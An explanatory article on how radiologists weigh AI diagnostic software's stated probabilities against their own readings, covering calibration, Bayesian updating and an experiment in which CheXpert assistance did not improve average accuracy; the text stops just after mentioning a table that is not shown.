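# How radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI system's stated confidence, and why accuracy can fall

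## What does the software tell the radiologist, and what does its confidence mean?

Radiologists are physicians who read medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and report their findings to the doctor who ordered them. Many now work with software that analyses the same image and shows its own result, often an estimated probability of disease. The radiologist then has to make one decision from two readings. Radiologists do not always gain from the second reading, and on some kinds of case it makes them less accurate. In principle it could only help on average, because a radiologist who knew it to be worthless could ignore it.

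### One chest X-ray

A physician orders a chest X-ray, and the image shows an opacity, a pale patch where healthy lung, which is mostly air, would look dark. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain the radiologist's job. The patch could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but the image alone can't confirm it, so the radiologist checks the patient's history. A persistent cough fits pneumonia. Without one, blood becomes more plausible, and with it cancer. Physicians vary in how much history they send. Some ask about a specific disease, some write down only the main symptom, and some send no clinical information.

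The radiologist judges how likely each finding is, which reports usually express in words such as "unlikely" or "possible". The radiologist also recommends whether to follow up with further tests or treatment, which have costs and risks. An unaided reading is a judgement the radiologist makes without seeing any software output.

### What appears on the screen

The simplest output is a yes/no flag, which triage software uses to alert clinicians to images that look urgent. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's product classification, this type of device provides nothing from its image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. The rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, adds that the device does not direct attention to a specific location in the image. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan therefore knows that the software prioritised it, but has to find the reason alone.

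Other products mark a region of the image. For example, Chest-CAD highlights suspicious areas on chest X-rays and sorts them into categories, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation of radiological devices. A mark shows the radiologist where to look but not how suspicious the area is, so some products add a numerical suspicion score. The manufacturer chooses the scale, and a higher score means more suspicious.

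The most informative of these outputs is a probability. CheXpert, an academic chest X-ray system that Agarwal and colleagues use, produces one for each disease it covers. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, argues in Knowable Magazine that software should give a confidence estimate instead of a yes or no, because no radiologist can know the details of every system on the market.

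The software's stated confidence is the probability it gives that a finding is present. A low probability is easy to misread as low confidence, but 3% indicates high confidence that the finding is absent. Probabilities around 50% indicate uncertainty.

Whatever the form, the software usually assists the radiologist, who makes the decision. The federal rule for software that characterises possible cancers, eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves diagnosis and patient management to the clinical user. For software that both detects and characterises findings, the FDA definition in ODT's *FDA Defines Radiological Computer Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2018) states that it does not replace a complete review by a clinician. Most authorised detection and diagnosis products fit this supporting role, according to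 *From X-Rays to AI*.

The FDA's public list of authorised AI medical devices has 1,430 entries with decision dates up to December 2025, and the agency's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them, according to a peer-reviewed count that GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises. The FDA warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. The radiology entries include whole MRI scanners and programs for planning radiotherapy, so only some of them give a radiologist an opinion about a finding.

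### From a score to a probability

A score of 0.7 looks like a probability of 70%. Whether it is one depends on what happens to the patients who receive it.

In this invented example, a hospital runs pneumonia software on 1,000 chest X-rays. The software shows only five different scores, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The hospital then finds out which patients had pneumonia and counts them.

| Score shown | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
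|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 have the finding. This system is badly calibrated, since only 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 0.7 had pneumonia. If its scores were accurate, we would expect 300 of the 1,000 patients to have pneumonia, but only 140 did.

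Once someone has counted how often disease was present at each score, the correction is simple. The software can show 40% where it used to show 0.7, 20% where it used to show 0.5, and so on. The same correction works on radiologists' own reported probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues apply it in one of their checks. A manufacturer may or may not have corrected its software's scores, and the number on the screen looks much the same either way.

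The correction also becomes inaccurate at hospitals where the disease is more or less common. Suppose the software was corrected at a hospital where 14% of patients have pneumonia, then installed at one where only 5% do. If it scores sick and healthy patients just as it did before, only about 18% of the patients whose reports say 40% will have pneumonia, because a rarer disease produces more false alarms for each true one.

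Calibration is also different from the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. The usual measure of that ability is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The software in the table has a respectable AUC of about 0.86 both before and after the correction. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and replacing 0.7 with 40% and 0.5 with 20% doesn't change their order.

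Suppose a second program ignores the image and shows 14% for every patient. It is perfectly calibrated, since 14% of the patients do have pneumonia. But its AUC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie, and a radiologist could learn nothing from it about a particular patient. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that software can distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it. Nor does a high AUC show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of pneumonia.

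### How probable is probable enough?

The software and the radiologist can each make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reported finding that the patient does not have, and it leads to needless tests, worry and perhaps treatment. A false negative is a missed finding. The two errors are rarely equally serious, and their relative seriousness determines how probable a disease must be before follow-up makes sense.

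Agarwal and colleagues set the decision out as follows. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, let *c*(FP) be the cost of a false positive, and let *c*(FN) be the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. Recommending follow-up is a mistake if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*(FP). Recommending nothing is a mistake if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is *p* × *c*(FN). Follow-up is the better choice when

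*p* / (1 − *p*) > *c*(FP) / *c*(FN),

which is the same as *p* > *c*(FP) / (*c*(FP) + *c*(FN)).

If a false positive is half as bad as a false negative, the threshold for recommending follow-up is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. If they are equally bad, it is one half. For a disease where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it drops to 10%, and the radiologist should recommend follow-up for many patients who are probably healthy. In the model, radiologists can differ in how they weigh the two errors. Two radiologists can therefore agree that a patient has a 25% chance of pneumonia and still make opposite recommendations, without either having misread the image.

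Poor calibration causes harm when it puts a score on the wrong side of the decision threshold. If a false positive counts as 1 unit of harm and a false negative as 2, the threshold for recommending follow-up is a one-third probability of pneumonia. A radiologist who reads the score of 0.5 as a 50% probability will recommend follow-up for all 150 patients who received it. Only 20% of them have pneumonia, which is below the threshold, so this produces 120 false positives and 120 units of harm. Recommending no follow-up would have missed 30 cases, for 60 units of harm. Misreading the scale therefore doubled the harm for this group, even though the software ranked patients no worse than before.

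Even a well-calibrated number leaves the radiologist something to do. CheXpert, for instance, uses only the X-ray. It has no access to the cough. Take the 100 patients in the table whose corrected probability is 40%, and suppose that half of them have a persistent cough. Of those 50, 30 have pneumonia; of the 50 without a cough, 10 do. The figure of 40% was right for the group as a whole, yet the radiologist who reads the history can replace it with 60% for some patients and 20% for others, and 20% falls below the threshold. (The missing cough is still a reason to think about cancer, which is a separate finding with a threshold of its own.)

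### The answer key

All of this assumes that someone knows which patients had pneumonia, but often nobody knows for certain. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors tend to order it only for patients whose X-ray already looked suspicious. An enlarged heart is an extreme case, because only surgery or an autopsy can confirm it without imaging.

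Researchers therefore score readings against a diagnostic standard, often the pooled opinion of a panel of experts. Agarwal and colleagues used five experienced chest radiologists, each of whom gave a probability for each finding. A finding counts as present if the average of the five probabilities exceeds 50%, even if most of the panel thought it more likely absent. For example, probabilities of 90%, 80%, 40%, 35% and 30% average 55%, so the finding counts as present.

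"Accuracy" then means agreement with the panel. This standard is sensible, since most patients would be better off with the pooled view of five specialists than with the view of one radiologist, and the FDA often accepts similar standards when it evaluates devices. But if software detected a real disease that all five experts missed, it would be marked wrong. The five experts also saw the clinical history along with the X-ray, which makes the test harder for software that uses only the X-ray.

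### Three comparisons

Whether the software "helps" depends on what the assisted radiologist is compared with: the same radiologist unaided, the software alone, or the best possible combination of the two.

The 1,000 patients show how far apart the answers can be. If the hospital let the corrected software decide alone, with the threshold at one third, it would order follow-up for the 150 patients with scores of 0.7 and 0.9, in the bottom two rows. The software's mistakes would total 190 units, with 70 for false positives and 120 for the 60 missed cases. Suppose a radiologist's mistakes on the same patients total 230 units unaided and 205 with the software on screen. The radiologist has improved by 25 units, but the hospital would have done better to leave the decisions to the software. Neither result is the best possible, because taking the cough into account alongside the software's number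 in just one row of the table lowers the total from 190 to 170.

A radiologist and software achieve complementarity when they are more accurate together than the better of the two is alone. In the example, that would require a cost below 190. Improving on the unaided radiologist is a weaker result, because a radiologist who performs poorly alone can achieve it by copying the software.

There is good reason to think that a radiologist and an AI system could do better together than either would alone. In Knowable Magazine, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, imagines software that detects 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans, where radiologists detect 90%. Radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the software misses. If they caught half, the pair could detect up to 97.5% of the nodules. But accepting every nodule that either one reports would also mean accepting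 the false positives of both, so the radiologist has to judge, case by case, whose reading to trust.

The best combination gives all the information in both readings exactly the weight it deserves. It is a benchmark, and real people may not combine readings this way. On average, it is at least as good as either reading alone, because it could ignore the weaker one.

US regulation emphasises the first comparison. The eCFR rule for cancer-characterising software requires the manufacturer to show that the device improves readers' performance, and also to submit results for the device alone. The software in the example would meet the first requirement, because 205 is less than 230. The rule does not require the assisted radiologist to do better than the software alone.

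## How should two uncertain readings of the same image be combined?

The best possible combination follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia. A radiologist studies one patient's X-ray and estimates a 30% probability of pneumonia, and the software gives the same estimate. Both are well calibrated. The correct combined probability can be 30%, the average of the two, but it can also be 62% or 18%, and the two estimates alone aren't enough to determine which.

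### Deriving the rule

Suppose the X-rays and histories of 1,000 patients give a radiologist the same impression, and without AI the radiologist estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia for each patient. If the radiologist is calibrated, 300 of them have pneumonia and 700 do not. The odds of pneumonia (the number with it divided by the number without it) are 300/700, or 3 to 7.

Now suppose the software shows a score for each patient, and that score is 30% for 27 in every 100 patients with pneumonia and 7 in every 100 without it. Then 81 of the 300 patients with pneumonia and 49 of the 700 without it get that score. A radiologist who sees a score of 30% knows that the patient is one of these 130, of whom 81, or 62%, have pneumonia.

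The odds went from 300/700 to 81/49, which is 300/700 multiplied by 27/7. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more often this output appears when the finding is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log [P(F | R, S) / P(not F | R, S)] = log [P(F | R) / P(not F | R)] + log [P(S | F, R) / P(S | not F, R)]

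F means that the finding is present, R is everything the radiologist has taken from the image and the history, and S is the software's output. The left side is the posterior log-odds, meaning the log-odds after both readings. The right side adds the radiologist's own log-odds to the log-likelihood ratio of the software's output. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. In the example, with natural logarithms, the sum is −0.85 + 1.35 = 0.50, which converts to a probability of 62%.

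Because of the R in the last term, the rule uses how often the software shows this score among patients who already look alike to the radiologist. That frequency differs from how often the software shows the score among all the hospital's patients.

### Two estimates of 30%

The software's number has to become a likelihood ratio before it can enter the sum. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds of pneumonia at this hospital are 1 to 9. Among all patients with a software score of 30%, they are 3 to 7. Across the hospital, then, the score must be 27/7, or about 3.9, times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. (Adding the two log-odds directly would give about 16%, because it would count the 10% base rate twice.)

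If the software's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the ratio of 27/7 also holds among the patients who look alike to the radiologist, and the answer is 62%. Independence here means that, among patients with pneumonia, the radiologist's impression does not help predict the software's score, and that the same is true among patients without pneumonia. The two readings will still tend to agree overall, since both respond to disease. They might be roughly independent in this sense if the radiologist's suspicion came from a cough and a fever, and the software's score came from a faint pattern in the image that the radiologist had missed. Few healthy patients would have both the symptoms and the pattern.

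Now suppose the software responds only to the hazy patch that the radiologist saw. All 1,000 patients get a score of 30%, whether or not they have pneumonia. The likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the probability stays at 30% because the second reading only repeats the first. If the readings partly overlap, the probability may fall in between. For example, it is 46% if the score is twice as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without.

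The same pair of probabilities can call for different conclusions because a probability gives the strength of the evidence behind a reading but not its content. This is true even when each reading is perfectly calibrated by itself. To learn how much the software adds to the radiologist's reading, someone has to collect both readings and the diagnosis for many patients and analyse them together.

To estimate the benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues record the probabilities that radiologists report without the software, then train a statistical model to predict the expert panel's answer from those probabilities and the software's. Subtracting the radiologist's log-odds from the model's gives the evidence that the software adds. The method relies on the reported probabilities to capture whatever the two readings share. A radiologist might notice a shadow without changing any of the reported probabilities,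 and the estimate of what the software adds could include evidence that the radiologist already had. To reduce this risk, they also give the model the radiologist's probabilities for the patient's other conditions.

### Why a correct reader cannot lose on average

A radiologist who knows the correct probability of disease for every combination of their own impression and the software's output can choose the decision with the lower expected loss in each case. The decision they would have made unaided is still available, so their expected loss is never higher than it would be with that decision. Their average loss across all combinations is therefore no higher than it would be without the software.

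Individual patients can still fare worse, because a misleading score will sometimes lead even a perfect reader to abandon a correct diagnosis. But the guarantee applies to any group of cases that the reader can identify from the two readings, such as all patients with software scores between 40% and 60%. If radiologists reliably make worse decisions for such a group with the software's help than without it, they are not using it correctly.

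The guarantee applies to the harm from mistakes, and the number of mistakes can rise even as the harm falls. For example, a radiologist might put the probability of pneumonia at 30% for each of 100 patients, then raise it to a correct 40% after seeing the software's output. The earlier threshold for follow-up was one third, because a miss counts as twice as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up. Without the software, the radiologist recommends follow-up for none of these patients and misses 40 cases, which is 80 units of harm. With it, the radiologist recommends follow-up for all of them, and 60 are unnecessary, which is 60 units. Researchers who use another measure of accuracy should therefore work out what a reader who follows Bayes' rule would have scored on it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate this for their main measure, the distance between the reported probability and the panel's answer.

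The radiologist must also have correct beliefs about how accurate the software is. A radiologist who greatly overestimates its accuracy can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still make worse judgements than they would without it.

### Giving evidence the wrong weight

To describe how real readers depart from the rule, Agarwal and colleagues attach a weight to each of its two parts:

posterior log-odds = *b* × (log-likelihood ratio of the software's output) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

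Both weights are zero or positive. When both equal 1 and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist has seen, the equation is Bayes' rule. A radiologist underweights the software if *b* is smaller than *d*, and overweights it if *b* is larger. Agarwal and colleagues call these errors automation neglect and automation bias, respectively, although "automation bias" more often means following wrong software output, whatever the reason.

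In the case where both readings are 30% and the evidence is independent, the correct combined answer is 62%. A radiologist with *d* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 arrives at 46%, and with *b* = 2 instead, at 86%.

The weighted form goes back to Grether's *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980). Psychologists had claimed that people ignore base rates when they revise their beliefs. Grether thought the existing evidence was flawed, so he restated the claim within a more general model and ran a new experiment. The claim held up for subjects who were inexperienced or had no financial motive to be accurate, but the results for other subjects supported it less clearly. In a later experiment, Grether's *Testing Bayes rule and the representativeness heuristic* found that subjects gave nonsensical or incoherent answers three times as often when they weren't paid for accuracy, though most subjects behaved reasonably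 either way. Agarwal and colleagues use the radiologist's own judgement in place of the base rate and treat the software's output as the new evidence.

The weights describe how radiologists behave but don't explain why. A radiologist with a low *b* may be reasoning badly, or reasoning well from the mistaken belief that the software is poor, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open which it is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise beliefs after seeing AI recommendations, estimates similar weights and also finds underweighting.

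### Which errors make assistance harmful?

The software makes a difference only when it changes the radiologist's decision. Because the only options are follow-up and no follow-up, either the old decision or the new one then matches the Bayesian's, and the other is a mistake. Assistance is therefore safe in every case only if every changed decision matches the Bayesian's.

Underweighting passes this test when *d* = 1, meaning the radiologist keeps full weight on their own evidence. The software's evidence then moves the radiologist's probability from its unaided value toward the correct one, but not all the way, so it can cross the threshold for follow-up only if the correct probability does too.

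In the independent case, the radiologist starts at 30%, the correct answer is 62% and the threshold is one third. With *b* = 0.5, the radiologist reaches 46% and recommends follow-up, which is right. With *b* = 0.05, the radiologist reaches only 31% and doesn't recommend it. The patient loses the benefit of the software but is no worse off than without it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this holds for every pair of readings and every threshold. Underweighting alone can therefore waste nearly all of the software's value, but it can't explain a fall in accuracy if accuracy is measured by the expected loss from decisions.

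Overweighting fails the test because the radiologist's estimate can cross a threshold that the correct probability does not reach. Suppose a radiologist puts a patient's chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the software's output is 1.5 times as common among similar patients with pneumonia as among those without it. The correct probability is 27%, which is too low to justify follow-up. With *b* = 2, the radiologist arrives at 36% and orders follow-up.

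Overweighting the AI's output does harm when that output is moderately informative. Very weak evidence won't change even an overweighting radiologist's decision, and strong evidence would justify changing it. Overweighting is therefore certain to do harm for some possible readings, but not necessarily on average. A radiologist who overweights excellent software could still do better with it than without it.

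The condition that *d* = 1 matters. Suppose the radiologist puts a patient at 20%, and the software adds no information. If merely having a second opinion makes the radiologist discount their own evidence, with *d* = 0.4, the estimate rises to 36% and crosses the threshold. This can happen even when *b* is smaller than *d*. It could not happen with a threshold of 50%, because shrinking log-odds towards zero never moves a probability past 50%. Agarwal and colleagues concentrate on *d* = 1 because their estimate of *d* is close to 1.

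### Counting the same evidence twice

In dependence neglect, the radiologist misjudges what the software's output adds, whereas in the earlier errors the radiologist knew what it added but gave it the wrong weight. The radiologist treats the output as independent evidence, and so uses the hospital-wide ratio of 27/7 when the rule requires the ratio among patients who look alike to the radiologist.

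In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) studied the mistake in a much simpler setting. Their participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one other computer's. The second group could work out the other three estimates from these, so both groups had the same information.

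In one task the four numbers were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where the last three are averages of A's 12 and each of the other numbers. Anyone who treated these as four separate estimates and averaged them would answer 9.88, which is higher than 7.75 because A's high number is included in all four. The median answer was 8 in the group that saw the original numbers and 9.1 in the group that saw the averages. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks.

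Enke and Zimmermann measure the error with a naivety parameter, χ, which runs from 0 for no neglect to 1 for complete neglect:

belief = mean of all four numbers + (3/8) × χ × (A's number − mean of the other three)

The median of 9.1 corresponds to a χ of about 0.6, but few people were near the middle. Most either came close to the correct answer or neglected the overlap almost completely. Tripling the payment for accuracy made people work longer but did not reduce the error. The error essentially disappeared with only two computers and one average.

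These participants had a diagram showing exactly how the numbers arose. A radiologist has no such diagram, and can't work out what the software's score would be without the hazy patch. The problem in radiology is harder in that respect, though results from students guessing at containers are weak evidence of how trained physicians will handle it.

In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, double-counting makes people overshoot. A similar error occurs in the case where the radiologist and the software both estimate 30%, if the software has used only the evidence the radiologist already had. The correct estimate is still 30%, but the radiologist raises it to 62% and orders follow-up for patients who should not have it. For every 100 such patients, this causes 70 units of harm, compared with 60 if the radiologist had ignored the software.

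### When the update goes in the wrong direction

Agarwal and colleagues allow the two readings to depend on each other in any way, and the radiologist can then make a worse error than overshooting. In the next invented example, 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The radiologist's unaided estimates and the software's score of 30% are both calibrated.

| Radiologist's unaided estimate | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Patients the software scores at 30% | Of these, with pneumonia | Correct probability given both |
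|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 750 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 68 | 12 | 18% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 27 | 30% |

At this hospital, the software gives clear lungs very low scores, and it gives most patients with pneumonia scores above 30%. For someone who knows nothing else about the patient, a score of 30% rules out clear lungs and raises the probability of pneumonia to three times the base rate. But a radiologist who has seen a suspicious patch already knows that the lungs aren't clear. Among patients with such a patch, a score of 30% is comparatively low, and it is twice as common in those without pneumonia as in those with it. The score should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 18%. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence raises the estimate to 62% instead.

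Whether dependence neglect does harm depends on how the radiologist's update compares with the correct one. If it is in the opposite direction, as here, the software can only make the radiologist's judgement worse. If the radiologist updates in the right direction but by too little, the software helps, for the same reason that underweighting is safe. If the radiologist updates in the right direction but by too much, the result depends on the unaided estimate and the threshold. The radiologist may overshoot harmlessly, or may cross a threshold that the correct probability doesn't reach.

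Agarwal and colleagues prove that a radiologist who neglects dependence can lose from assistance for some readings, whatever the threshold and whatever positive values *b* and *d* take. The proof does not establish that such readings are common enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. That an average loss is at least possible follows from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which models a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent. The expected loss with assistance is

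1/*T* + 2λτ(A)/*T*², where *T* = τ(0) + τ(H) + τ(A).

The three τ terms measure the precision of the initial belief, the human's evidence and the software's evidence, and λ measures the overlap between the two sets of evidence. Suppose the τ terms are 1, 2 and 2. Working alone, the human has an expected loss of 1/3 (about 0.33). With assistance, the expected loss is 0.20 if the evidence is independent, and it rises with the overlap to 0.36 at λ = 1, so the human does worse on average with the software than without it. A Bayesian's expected loss would still be 0.33 at λ = 1, because the software then only duplicates what the human knows.

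A radiologist can underweight the software and also ignore the dependence between the two readings, and the errors may partly cancel. When the software has only repeated the radiologist's evidence, the estimate should stay at 30%, and with *b* = 0.25 it rises to 38% rather than 62%. In the example where the score should have lowered the estimate to 18%, the same radiologist also arrives at 38%. The low weight makes this error smaller too, but the estimate still rises when it should fall, and it crosses the threshold for follow-up.

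## What happened when 227 radiologists were shown a system's probabilities?

In theory, a radiologist who misuses the software's output can do worse with it than without it. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without CheXpert's probabilities. CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they moved their estimates towards its probabilities, yet their average accuracy did not improve. They became more accurate when CheXpert gave a finding a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability.

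### How the experiment worked

The radiologists saw X-rays under four conditions: alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the software's probabilities, and with both. Because the researchers varied the history and the software separately, they could measure the value of each. The history included the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert uses.

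The X-rays came from 324 patients in Stanford University's healthcare system, none of whom had an earlier X-ray for comparison. CheXpert is a neural network from 2019, and its developers trained it on 224,316 other chest X-rays.

Most of the 227 radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam. About 14% of the participants were based in the United States, and about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

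After some instruction and 50 example cases, the radiologists began reading. For each finding, they used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present. The slider had six labelled ranges, from "highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "highly likely" (90% and above). Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also chose whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

The five chest radiologists who set the diagnostic standard worked at Mount Sinai, and each had at least ten years' experience. They read all 324 X-rays without the software. The main analysis covers two broad findings the researchers had registered in advance. One is airspace opacity, the kind of pale patch pneumonia causes. The other is cardiomediastinal abnormality, which includes problems of the heart and the central part of the chest.

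Ideally, the same radiologist would read the same patient's case both with and without the software. But a radiologist who has seen the software's probability may remember it when reading the same case again. The researchers used three designs to deal with this.

| Design | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Procedure | Readings per radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Each patient once, with 15 patients under each condition | 60 |
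| 2 | 33 | 60 | Each patient four times, once under each condition, at least two weeks apart | 240 |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Each patient twice, first without the software and then with it | 100 |

No patient appears twice in Design 1, so memory can't affect the results, but the design also can't show how the software changed a radiologist's mind about a particular patient. Design 2 can show this if two weeks (the "washout") is long enough to forget. It seems to have been long enough, because radiologists moved towards the software's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had only seen it in an earlier session.

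In Design 3, radiologists do all their unaided readings before they see the software's output, so they can't be influenced by remembering it. But they might change an estimate simply because they are looking at the X-ray again. The researchers looked for such effects in Designs 1 and 2, where the order of the conditions varied. Practice made the radiologists faster but not detectably more accurate.

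Together the designs produced 41,920 observations, each of them one radiologist's judgement of one finding in one patient under one condition.

### No gain on average

CheXpert's AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. It outperformed 89% of them for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 42% for edema, a build-up of fluid.

The researchers estimated what the best combination could achieve by fitting a formula that predicts the panel's answer from the software's probability and the radiologist's unaided one. The combination reached an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. The formula gives every radiologist's estimate the same weight regardless of skill, so the best radiologists can still outperform it.

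Without CheXpert's output, the radiologists gave probabilities that differed from the software's by an average of 21 percentage points. Seeing the output reduced that gap by 18.3%.

The researchers measured accuracy by the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, which counts as 100% if the finding is present and 0% if it is absent. A radiologist who says 70% is 30 points off if the panel marked the finding present, and 70 points off otherwise. With only the X-ray, radiologists were off by an average of 22.6 points. Adding the software raised that average by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so the true effect is probably between half a point better and about one point worse. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, at least when measured against the panel's answers.

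Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the deviation by 4.0%, or 0.9 points. This small gain shows that the radiologists could use extra information and that the experiment could detect the improvement. Showing the history did not make the software noticeably more or less helpful.

The software also added about six seconds, or 4%, to each reading. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same data, likewise finds that radiologists took longer with the software.

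Agarwal and colleagues stated their main result less precisely in earlier versions of the paper. They wrote in one abstract that providing AI predictions "does not always improve performance", whereas the version of 12 August 2026 reports no improvement on average.

### Where assistance helped and where it hurt

The average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. The researchers first sorted the cases from all three designs into five equal ranges of the software's probability. Assistance made the radiologists significantly more accurate when the software put the probability below 20%. It made them less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the scale, where they also made more decisions that disagreed with the panel. There was some sign of improvement between 60% and 80%, but there were too few cases to be confident of it.

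The researchers then sorted the cases by the radiologist's own unaided probability. They could do this only in Designs 2 and 3, where the same radiologist read the same patient with and without AI assistance. Assistance helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been sure that the finding was absent.

| Cases sorted by | Assistance helped when | Assistance hurt when |
|---|---|---|
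| The software's probability | The software was sure the finding was absent | The software was unsure |
| The radiologist's unaided probability | The radiologist was unsure | The radiologist was sure the finding was absent |

In each of these groups, a radiologist who used the software's probabilities correctly would be at least as accurate on average with them as without them, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were misusing them. They explain the pattern with a fitted model in which radiologists give the software's probability too little weight and also treat it as independent of their own judgement when the two are related (dependence neglect).

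Some of the apparent harm could come from the way they measure accuracy. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of an opacity. A radiologist who reports 20% will be off by 32 points on average, but one who reports 5% will be off by only 23. The measure rewards pushing low probabilities towards zero, so software that replaced an overconfident 5% with a correct 20% would seem to have made the radiologist worse. (The bonus described below uses squared error, which doesn't have this problem.)

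Decisions are a useful second measure, but they also have a weakness, because the researchers count every disagreement with the panel as equally incorrect. An unnecessary follow-up therefore counts as much as a missed disease, even for radiologists who consider a miss worse. The radiologists recommended follow-up in 31% of cases, although the panel judged only about 15% of the findings to be present. In *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, a student's reanalysis of the data, Patel found that the odds of a follow-up recommendation were higher with the software than with clinical history alone. Some of those extra follow-ups could be reasonable decisions that this measure counts as mistakes.

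Two further analyses are the best answer to both worries. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' probabilities for poor calibration, the pattern across the groups remained. They also estimated that a correct reader would have improved on the same measure with the software, including in cases where the software was unsure. The measure's bias toward low numbers therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, the researchers pooled readings made with and without the software to make the correction, so it assumes that a reported 20% means the same in both.

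### Would a second look have changed the answer anyway?

The breakdown by the radiologist's own probability is also hard to interpret because radiologists aren't perfectly consistent. Someone who puts a patient at 10% today might say 50% in two weeks. The researchers sorted the cases by the unaided reading, then compared the accuracy of that same reading with a later, assisted one. Some of the change would have occurred even without the software.

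In this invented example, a radiologist reads 300 X-rays twice, unaided. Each reading is calibrated. Of the 100 patients given a probability of 10% the first time, 20 are given 50% the second time. Of the 100 given 50% the first time, 20 drop to 10% and 20 rise to 90%. Of the 100 given 90% the first time, 20 drop to 50%.

| Probability at first reading | Patients | Patients with the finding | Average deviation, first reading | Average deviation, second reading |
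|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 18 points | 22 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 points | 42 points |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 18 points | 22 points |
| All patients | 300 | 150 | 28.7 points | 28.7 points |

The radiologist is exactly as accurate the second time as the first, yet the estimates seem to have got worse for patients the radiologist was sure about and better for patients the radiologist was unsure about. This is regression to the mean. Each estimate is partly due to chance, so when the first is close to 0%, the next one for the same patient tends to be less extreme, and when the first is 50%, the next is often closer to the truth.

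Noise alone can therefore produce the pattern that Agarwal and colleagues found, in which the probabilities had no average effect but helped unsure radiologists and hurt sure ones. How much of their result noise explains depends on how much a radiologist's unaided estimates vary from one reading to the next. Their robustness checks don't settle this. Recalibrating the probabilities doesn't remove the problem, since both readings in the example are perfectly calibrated. When the researchers fit their model of belief updating, they do allow for this noise by using other radiologists' readings of the same patient. They could also use those readings to sort the cases here.

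Design 2 allows another check because each radiologist read every patient's case twice without the software, once with the history and once without it. A researcher could sort the cases by one reading and use the other to measure unaided accuracy. The comparison would be imperfect because the history might also have changed the estimate.

The breakdown by the software's probability doesn't have this weakness, because CheXpert's probability for a given X-ray is fixed and isn't one of the readings whose accuracy the researchers compare. The finding that radiologists do worse when the software is unsure is therefore the more trustworthy of the two.

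### How much depends on the panel?

The expert panel can be wrong, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other diagnostic standards. In one version they kept only the cases where the panel's average probability was clearly different from 50%. In another they counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 30%. They also compared each radiologist's assessment with the panel's average without turning that average into a yes or no. Finally, they replaced the panel's readings with those the other participants made without the software.

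The last column of the table shows the effect of adding the software to the X-ray alone. A positive number means the radiologists moved further from the standard. The standard errors are all 0.3 or 0.4 points.

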